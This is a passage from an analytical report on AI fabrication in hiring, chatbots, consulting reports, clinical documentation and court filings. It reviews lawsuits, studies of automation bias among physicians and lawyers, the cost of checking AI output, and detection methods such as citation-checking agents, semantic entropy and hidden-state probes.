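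Most research on AI in hiring addresses faults other than fabrication. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), for instance, tests whether a CV's presentation affects how it is treated when the candidate's competence stays the same. Nghiem and colleagues mainly tested whether the fourth sentence of a summary changed with the applicant's name, and sometimes it did. These are serious problems, but studying them reveals little about fabrication, because a model could invent facts about every group equally often and still pass a test for bias.

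### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over AI in hiring is also about discrimination. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, some of which use its features to compare CVs with job postings. Derek Mobley and other rejected applicants allege that these features discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Workday told ITPro that it rejects the allegations (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*).

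In May 2025 a federal court in San Francisco let the age claim against Workday proceed provisionally as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, also allowed claims under California law (Miller, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*, 2026).

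The dispute is now over whether the applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the wider classes that the plaintiffs want, which it says could include millions of people. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments:

- Employers decide whom to reject, and each one chooses which features to switch on.
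- For most of the 15,000 people, there is "no evidence" that the AI features scored or screened them at all.
- The plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The third argument is good if its figures are right, because it suggests that many of these applicants would have had the same results without the software. The second also exposes a difficulty for applicants, since companies seldom disclose in rejection letters whether software scored the application. An applicant who cannot find that out has almost no chance of finding a false sentence in the file.

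### The Eightfold lawsuit and the right to dispute a report

The lawsuit against Eightfold, another supplier of hiring software, bears more directly on fabrication because it concerns whether applicants can see and correct the data a company holds on them. Two applicants sued in a California court in January 2026, and the case is now in federal court. They allege that Eightfold gathers personal data from sources such as social media, some of it inaccurate or incomplete, and scores each candidate's likelihood of success (Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*). It also allegedly applies labels such as "team player" and "introvert" before any person reads the application (Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026)). The reported allegations do not include any claim that a language model made up text.

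The plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that covers background checks as well as credit reports. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) sets out several of its requirements. An employer that intends to reject someone because of a consumer report must first notify them and give them a copy, then wait a reasonable time, and send a second notice if it still rejects them. The company that compiled the report must also let the person challenge inaccuracies.

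Whether the law applies is unsettled. In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it sells software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), the law firm Fox Rothschild argues that the law is more likely to cover a tool that generates scores and inferences than one that only organises facts such as job titles. Built In reports that a federal agency issued guidance in 2024 saying the law covered hiring scores, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the suit as a test of the theory.

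If the plaintiffs win, the ruling would help applicants most in disputing invented facts. The nurse in the earlier example could disprove "registration lapsed in 2023" with a certificate, but she could do little about "introvert" because no document disproves it. The right's usefulness would also depend on what the report contains. If a model writes a false summary and other software turns it into a score, a report that lists only the score would hide the fabrication. Applicants would need to see the generated text and its sources.

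Applicants would also need to see an error in time to correct it. Romero (2026), in *Class action accuses HR-Revolution of inaccurate employee background reporting*, describes a worker who had to leave the same day after a background report allegedly listed the same charges twice. Nobody has shown that AI caused that error, but an invented charge would do the same damage, and if a correction took a month, the employer might already have filled the job.

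A right of correction matters most when many employers use one stored profile. Suppose someone applies for 50 jobs and each employer's model writes its own summary. If each summary independently has a 2% chance of containing a damaging fabrication, the applicant has a 64% chance of having at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), but on average only one application is spoiled. If all 50 employers instead buy the same profile, and 2% of profiles contain such a fabrication, then 2% of applicants have all 50 applications spoiled. Each of them could fix every later application with one successful dispute.

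Data protection law in the European Union and Britain already lets people request their personal data and have inaccuracies corrected, but applicants will use these rights only if they suspect a problem or are curious.

### How well people hire without AI

Employers and suppliers can fairly reply that people choose staff poorly. In a 2004 field experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up CVs to American employers who were advertising jobs, and CVs with white-sounding names drew about 50% more calls than those with Black-sounding names. Other researchers have documented discrimination by private employers in India. Roy and colleagues also cite work by Hoffman and colleagues that linked managers' decisions to overrule a hiring test with shorter stays in the job. In their own test, Roy and colleagues found little or no bias based on applicants' names in any of the four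 models.

AI interviews also have practical advantages. The micro1 system evaluates every candidate for a role by the same method, and *Zara* (2025) describes how the company's interviewer gives candidates practice interviews and personal feedback. A recruiter with 1,000 applications may read only the first 100, so the other 900 people lose their chance even though no one has said anything false about them.

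These are good reasons to compare AI with real recruiters rather than ideal ones. But the evidence on recruiters is mostly about bias and poor judgement, and does not show how often they write down something an applicant never said. To find out, an employer could check assessments by people and by software against recordings of the same interviews.

### When a chatbot misstates company policy

A customer who receives false advice at least sees the false statement. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline refused.

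In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

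The case may not have involved an AI hallucination, though people often cite it as an example. Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The tribunal's reasoning still applies to language models, but other courts do not have to follow it. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses*, likewise concludes that a company is probably responsible for what its AI tells people when the AI acts as its agent.

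Liability compensates only people who discover the error and can prove it, as Moffatt could because he had kept a screenshot. If a wrong answer costs a customer C$650 but only one affected customer in 20 makes a successful claim, the company pays an average of about C$33 per wrong answer and has too little financial reason to prevent such errors. A cheap precaution is to have the chatbot display the relevant passage of the official policy.

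### KPMG's report on AI

Companies also publish false citations in reports meant to win business or influence. KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, published a paper on the benefits of AI in 2025 and withdrew it after an outside check found false citations. Moon (2026) covered the findings that June in *Report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI hallucinations*. Some reports that consultants have sold to governments also contained false citations.

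GPTZero, which checked the KPMG paper, also warned that hallucinated citations are on the rise, according to *Major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026). GPTZero sells detection tools and profits from that worry, so its view of the trend deserves some caution. Its findings about particular citations require less trust because anyone can look up whether a source exists. But nobody publicly did so for at least five months after KPMG published the paper, and in that time other companies could cite it or act on it.

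## Can the person who signs off catch fabrications?

The argument's fourth premise is that present safeguards put no reliable limit on error. The most common safeguard is sign-off, in which a named person approves an AI output and takes responsibility for it. Doctors sign off on notes, lawyers on briefs and editors on articles. How well this works depends on the share of fabrications the person catches. Suppose 3% of drafts contain a fabrication. If reviewers catch nine in ten, 0.3% of approved documents will contain one, but if they catch only one in three, 2% will.

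### Why reviewers miss fabrications

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians who used decision-support software. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed it in 2010 to people paying less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling when they have several things to watch at once.

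Fabrications are especially easy to miss because they are as fluent and plausible as the true sentences around them. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), 27 people viewed AI-generated text while researchers recorded their brain activity. Brain responses to fabricated and accurate words differed only when the person recognised the fabrication. The recordings therefore showed no sign of an unconscious response that reviewers could learn to notice.

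Good models rarely fabricate, which also makes their fabrications easier to miss. People searching for something rare, such as a weapon in airport luggage, miss it more often than they would if it were common. If one statement in 200 is false, a reviewer will check about 199 true ones for each false one, and may start to skim long before reaching it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

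### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by planting errors in AI advice and seeing who accepts them. Most of these experiments concern diagnosis, so the planted errors are wrong recommendations rather than invented facts about a patient.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with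 90.5% for the other group.

These averages include the three cases where both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice scored about 29 points lower on the other three. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger. The scores don't measure how often physicians caught errors, since a physician who never opened a recommendation avoided its error without catching it.

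The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also covers an earlier study of 223 health professionals, which suggests that it is. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell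 from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Automation bias seems to have done less harm in a trial of software that reads slides of lung tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and that pathologists worsened their diagnosis by adopting the error in only 12 of those cases. They did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they might have misread some of those slides even without the software.

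### When a source seems to support the error

Many suppliers add citations to AI answers so that users can check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how physicians use such citations. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. After each answer, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that retrieves passages from guidelines and a textbook. They also saw the passages CORA cited, with the relevant sentences already highlighted. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

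Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published totals also show what happened when they and CORA disagreed:

| Who was right at first | Decisions | Physician's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 31 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |

The 48 decisions in which only the physician was right come closest to testing sign-off. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of them (65%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

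These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random. Physicians who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to see support for the alternative. Still, the pattern fits a common mistake, which is to treat a passage as proof of the answer because it is about the right disease. Highlighting may encourage this mistake, but the study had no version without highlighting for comparison. A reviewer who uses a citation as a check has to ask whether the passage would support the answer without the surrounding explanation.

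### Whether people with AI do better than either alone

CORA by itself was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so physicians who used it did better than physicians alone but worse than CORA alone. If they had always known whether to keep their own answer or CORA's, they would have been right in 94% of decisions, but they could not reliably tell which of the two answers was wrong.

Other trials of diagnosis and treatment have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two by Goh and colleagues. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well. In the other, GPT-4 improved physicians' scores on patient-care tasks, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform the model alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming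 their own opinion, but physicians using AI again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. That makes sense if a person needs to know more than the AI to recognise its mistakes.

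This may also explain why physicians added so little in the diagnosis trials. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks. In a written case, the physician has no more information than the model. But a doctor who has just seen a patient remembers whether they examined a rash, so they can spot an invented examination without looking anything up. They lose this advantage as they forget the visit, and a colleague who signs the note instead doesn't have it at all.

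### Training and warnings

All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training did not fully protect them, though the trial cannot show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

Warnings look more promising when they concern a particular output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings with 72 AI-trained physicians, who evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green signal. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group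 without warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The researchers tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could explain the gain. A traffic light directs attention to specific cases, whereas a standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every output and soon becomes easy to ignore. But if the models behind the traffic light make the same error as ChatGPT, a green light gives the physician another reason to accept it.

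### What court filings show

Courts offer a test of sign-off outside the laboratory because lawyers already have to vouch for what they file. In American federal courts, lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. According to a staff summary of the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the lawyers broke the rules by signing and filing briefs that contained fabrications. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state court rule that explicitly requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

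Invented citations should also be among the easiest fabrications to catch, because a reader can look them up. Yet courts regularly see fake cases in signed filings, so a signature is not enough to ensure a check. Claims in a policy memo or clinical note are harder to verify, because, as *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of nonexistent references, points out, no index comparable to a library catalogue exists for them.

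Charlotin's database of such incidents held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, up from 1,455 in mid-May. *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material; an accusation by the other side is not enough. Readers can also submit cases. The entries for people who represented themselves provide little evidence about professional sign-off, but hundreds of others involve attorneys.

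Some of those attorneys worked at firms with elaborate safeguards. The New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell had comprehensive AI policies and training, but its lawyers did not follow them when preparing an emergency motion, according to *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026). The opposing firm found the errors. In another case, a lawyer told a federal judge in California that he had used Claude to draft a motion because of "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). The motion contained invented quotations. Deadlines encourage lawyers to use AI and leave them less time to check its output.

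People caught submitting fabrications do not always check properly the next time. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 Manhattan case, the judge and the opposing lawyers questioned the citations in the original brief. The two lawyers who had filed it responded with what they said were copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those as well, and they contained further false citations. Keckley (2025) reports in *Atty Apologizes For Citation Error In IP Dispute* that a New York lawyer in another case apologised for a false citation in a brief he filed after a judge had found nonexistent cases in an earlier one.

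The database counts only the fabrications that courts found in filings, so it cannot show how often lawyers catch them before filing. Suppose AI drafts contain 1,000 fake citations. If lawyers remove 900 before filing and courts notice half of the remaining 100, the courts find 50. If lawyers remove only 500 and courts notice a tenth of the rest, the courts also find 50. The database would show the same count in both cases, even though lawyers caught 90% of the fake citations in the first and 50% in the second.

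The decline in new cases during 2026 could come from better models, more careful lawyers or judges who no longer discuss every fabrication they find. Differences between countries may also reflect how often fabrications are detected. In October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases came from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software vendor, but American courts may be more likely to publish such rulings.

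A few entries may not involve AI at all. Charlotin makes an exception to his usual rule by including some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, and he calls this a judgement call. People can also produce a false citation by misreading their notes or copying another lawyer's mistake.

### The cost of checking

Even reviewers who know that models fabricate have a reason to skim, because a full check can use up most of the time that AI saves. The numbers below are illustrative.

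| Method | Drafting | Checking | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes | – | 20 minutes | – |
| AI draft, full check | 5 minutes | 12 minutes | 17 minutes | 3 minutes |
| AI draft, skim | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 7 minutes | 13 minutes |

A manager who considers only time will prefer skimming, although it leaves most claims unchecked. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this kind of saving borrowed time, which someone has to make up when an error comes to light. He proposes dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors to find how much time each extra error must take up before the saving disappears.

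Suppose 5% of the drafts contain a fabrication, and that the full check catches 90% of them and the skim 20%. Over 100 drafts, the skim saves another 1,000 minutes but lets through 3.5 more fabrications. It saves time overall only if each extra fabrication takes less than about 286 minutes, or just under five hours, to put right. That may be true of an internal memo, but it is very unlikely to be true of a prescription, where the patient who is harmed gets none of the time saved.

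Lijo applies the same calculation to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some instruction in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if finding and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

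Faster models don't solve this problem. If the AI in the example drafted instantly, a full check would still take 12 minutes, so the AI could save at most 8. GDPval, an OpenAI test built from professional tasks, gives more realistic proportions. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do one of its tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Even if drafts were instant and never needed correction, reviewing every one would limit the speed-up to about 3.7 times.

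Doctors may spend longer correcting an AI-drafted reply to a patient than they would need to write it themselves, according to researchers who studied 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). Doctors report that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. Tim Burdick, a doctor who worked on the study, guesses that a draft helps substantially only if the doctor has to change less than 30% of it. The researchers have not yet measured how long editing takes.

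### Oversight that only moves the blame

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, made the best-known criticism of human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the requirement makes a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt. When the system causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved the output, even though they chose the system and set the official's workload.

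Green's evidence came largely from software that scores or classifies people, but the experiments with language models support the same conclusion. Making clinicians responsible for AI-written notes does not give them the time or the recordings they need to check the notes. The threat of sanctions did not stop the lawyers in Charlotin's database from citing fake cases in court filings.

Despite Green's criticism, human review can still catch errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review works best when an output makes few claims, each claim has a source and the reviewer can compare the two quickly. A reviewer could have quickly checked the seven citations in the American grant notices, but nobody in a busy clinic can check every sentence of every consultation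 note this way.

Organisations can change these conditions. A hospital's software could link each statement in a note to the moment in the recording that supports it, so that the doctor can listen to a few seconds instead of the whole visit. Lijo's model of checking predicts that fewer errors get through when they are easier to find. It also predicts that a more accurate AI system mainly saves time, because people respond by checking less. These links would not reveal omissions, and Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that some doctors would accept a link that only looked relevant.

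Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that before an agency uses a system, it must show that its reviewers can catch the system's errors. That is fairly easy to show for a lawyer who opens every cited case. But when a doctor signs a 30-sentence note at the end of a long day, with no recording to consult, the available evidence does not establish a reliable upper limit on how many fabrications remain.

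## Can software detect fabrications or limit how often they occur?

Reviewers who cannot check every statement could let software choose which ones to check, or have it block doubtful ones. Developers have four main ways to do this: link the output to documents, compare several answers to the same question, examine the model's internal activity, or make the system abstain when it is too uncertain. All four catch some fabrications, so their value depends on what they miss and how often they raise false alarms.

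### What a detector leaves behind

Suppose a model writes 1,000 statements, of which 50 are false. A detector catches 80% of the false ones and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A reviewer who reads only the flagged statements checks 135 instead of 1,000, and about 30% of those 135 are false. Of the 865 statements the reviewer skips, 10 (about 1.2%) are false. The detector's recall, the share of false statements it catches, is 80%, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 30%.

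Longer documents are more likely to contain an error that the detector missed. If the reviewer corrects all 40 flagged errors, 1% of the original statements are still false. If the errors are independent, a note with 30 statements then has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of containing at least one false statement, compared with 79% without the detector.

False alarms make up a larger share of flags as models fabricate less often. If only 5 of the 1,000 statements were false, the same detector would catch 4 of them and raise about 100 false alarms. A reviewer who finds 25 true statements for every false one may soon ignore the flags.

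### Grounding a model in documents

Legal research tools have one of the longest records of grounding their answers in retrieved legal documents. Leading commercial tools still hallucinated more than 17% of the time in an early Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, according to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*. Suppliers have since changed their products, but a newer Stanford test also found poor results. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial tools on surveys of state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's tool was 58% accurate and Lexis+ AI 64%, both worse than a standard retrieval system. The errors included relevant laws that the tools failed to find, so these figures don't measure how often the tools fabricated.

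For *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight systems from two search methods and four language models, then asked them 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code. Software split each answer into single claims and compared them with the evidence. The best system used GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced. It made at least one unsupported claim in 20% of its answers on data protection and 8% of its answers on the civil code. The worst systems did so in nearly half of theirs.

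Only 1.5% of the best system's claims about data protection were unsupported, but its average answer made about 18 claims. When the researchers kept GPT-5 but changed how the system found passages, the share of data protection answers with an unsupported claim rose from 20% to 36%. An organisation that replaces its search software may therefore change its error rate even if it keeps the same model.

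Grounding works worst when a question assumes something false. Someone might ask how long a law gives companies to do something that the law does not require. The retrieved passages are about the right law, but the model has to reject the question's premise instead of giving a number. Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates for such questions in a separate handwritten set.

### Checking whether a citation is real

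Software can also check an answer after the model has written it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested this on 1,300 passages, most of them from American appeal briefs filed before 2022. They planted several kinds of error, such as citations to cases that do not exist and quotations with a word or two changed. Their checking system is an agent, a language model that can use other software over many steps. For each passage, it works roughly as follows:

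1. It lists every citation, along with any quotation and any claim about what the court decided.
2. It looks up each citation in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.
3. It compares the name of the case with the name in the database.
4. It searches the opinion for the quotation and for support for the claim.
5. It marks each item as correct, hallucinated or still pending, and searches elsewhere if the evidence is unclear.

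| System | Errors caught (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without the agent's tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 62.8% | 76.1% |

A court clerk who wants to miss as few errors as possible would prefer the GPT-5 agent, even though more than half of its flags are false alarms. A lawyer with ten minutes left before a deadline might prefer Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent), which raises fewer false alarms but misses over a third of the errors.

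The GPT-5 agent caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated rulings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Many page numbers appear only in paid databases, so a better model would not solve that problem. Missing records also cause false alarms. Of the 132 genuine citations in the test that a CourtListener lookup could not find, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 66%.

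The results may not hold for real filings. Liu and colleagues created most of the nonexistent citations by changing a volume or page number to something implausible, whereas a language model tends to invent plausible ones. Half of the excerpts from briefs contained an error, so precision would be lower in a set of mostly accurate filings. The typical passage had only two citations, while the longest brief in the collection had over 1,000. The agent did, however, find more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs.

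Checkers of scientific references face the same gaps. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) points out that a database may not yet include a recent article, so a missing reference is not necessarily fabricated. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) therefore classifies references as existing, fabricated or unresolved. The unresolved group contains both real and invented works, which a person has to tell apart.

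Determining whether a real source supports a claim is harder, because it requires interpretation. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a system called SemanticCite, which reads the full source and classes the claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or uncertain, with a weighted accuracy of 84%. Such a system needs a source to read and fails without warning if the model has also invented the web address, so checking that the source exists has to come first.

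### Comparing repeated answers

When no document is available, software can ask the model the same question several times. A model that is guessing will often give different answers. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, turns this idea into a number:

1. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Software groups the answers by meaning, so that "in 1912" and "the year was 1912" count as one answer.
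3. It calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups.

If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a model gives a ship's launch date as 1912 five times, 1915 three times and 1921 twice. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03. If all ten answers agree, it is 0. A system can flag any answer whose entropy exceeds a chosen limit.

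Comparing even two answers can remove many errors, as the consistency check by Kalai and colleagues did, but comparison fails when a model repeats the same false answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore says semantic entropy can detect a subset of hallucinations. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model repeated about 12% of its hallucinations word for word in all ten runs. The researchers propose training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, so that comparing answers can expose these errors.

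The problem is much worse among answers the model gives with high confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers to which two small models assigned a probability of at least 95%. Over 68% of the confident errors it studied persisted across ten repeats. The study measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Agreement between answers scored 0.54 for one model and 0.52 for the other, so it was almost useless for detecting these errors.

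Repeating a question also multiplies the cost of running the model, and the method works better for short answers than long ones. Two drafts of a discharge letter can both be true and still differ, because one mentions a follow-up appointment that the other leaves out.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A model may contain signs of an error that do not appear in its answer. As it processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that learns which patterns in those numbers tend to accompany false statements. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built one as follows:

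1. They had a model write long, detailed answers about people, scientific topics, court cases and other subjects.
2. A second model with web search marked each name, date and citation as supported or not.
3. They recorded the first model's hidden state at every token.
4. They trained the probe to predict the marks from the hidden states.

The simplest probe multiplies each number *h* in the hidden state by a learned weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total to a probability:

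P(fabricated) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe gives each name or date the highest probability among its tokens, since the only false part of "born in 2002" may be the last two digits.

On long answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this probe had an AUC of 0.87. A version that also made small adjustments to the model reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A probe adds almost no computation and can highlight a doubtful name as the model writes it.

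The probe learned from imperfect labels. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labeling system caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged names, dates and other details as errors. Since they used the same kind of labels to score the probe, its 0.90 partly measures how closely it agrees with a system that makes mistakes.

Other researchers have found serious flaws in how the field tests such detectors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 methods on six sets of test questions. Four of the sets put the correct answer in the prompt alongside a false one. On one of these, a program that compared only the wording of the two answers scored 0.98 without using any data from the model. A probe could also score highly there by picking up the same clues.

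In the other two sets, the models had answered freely. The best probes scored about 0.91 on one, HaluBench. Every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on the other, RAGTruth, where models worked from supplied passages and human experts marked the errors. That result matters most to hospitals and public bodies, because summarising supplied documents is much of what they use these models for.

Probes may also fail on new subjects. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that they performed close to chance outside their training data. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports a smaller loss for one design, 5 to 16 percentage points, when it moved from trivia to other kinds of questions. A hospital would still have to test a probe on its own notes, since neither result predicts how well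 the probe would work there.

Negation can reverse a probe's classifications. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain statements were almost perfect on similar statements. But probes on the model's early layers classified true statements containing "not" as false, and false ones as true. Probes on the middle layers largely avoided this error. Medical notes contain many negations, such as "no known allergies", so a test on plain statements could miss a dangerous fault.

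Detecting an error this way does not correct it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tried to push seven models towards true answers by shifting their internal activity along the direction the probe had found, but corrected none of the errors. In models with more than 410 million parameters, which include any an organisation is likely to use, simple scores based on the model's confidence in its output also detected errors better than the probes. The probes' one advantage was that they could raise a warning before the model wrote its first word.

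*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes during training to reward a model for retracting or correcting its hallucinations. Customers of commercial models normally cannot see the hidden states that probes read, so they depend on the developer to build and run any probe.

### Which errors the detectors find

Kim and colleagues also used their error categories to re-test 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They separately scored errors that rephrasing can correct, persistent errors that it cannot, and admissions of uncertainty.

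Seven of the methods rely on signs of uncertainty. On average, they gave their highest hallucination scores to responses in which the model expressed uncertainty, and they missed these least often. A detector can therefore do well in a test by flagging answers that already warn the reader, such as "I'm not sure, but it may be 1912", even though it is more likely to miss false answers stated confidently.

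Telling the models they could answer "I don't know" made this contrast sharper. On average, the seven detection methods missed half of the persistent errors that remained, up from about a third. The methods varied widely, so any one of them might do much better or worse. As models are trained to express doubt more often, the remaining errors may be the ones that uncertainty-based detectors are worst at finding.

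Persistent errors were also the hardest to correct, even for methods that supplied outside knowledge. Adding documents helps only if they contain the fact the model lacks.

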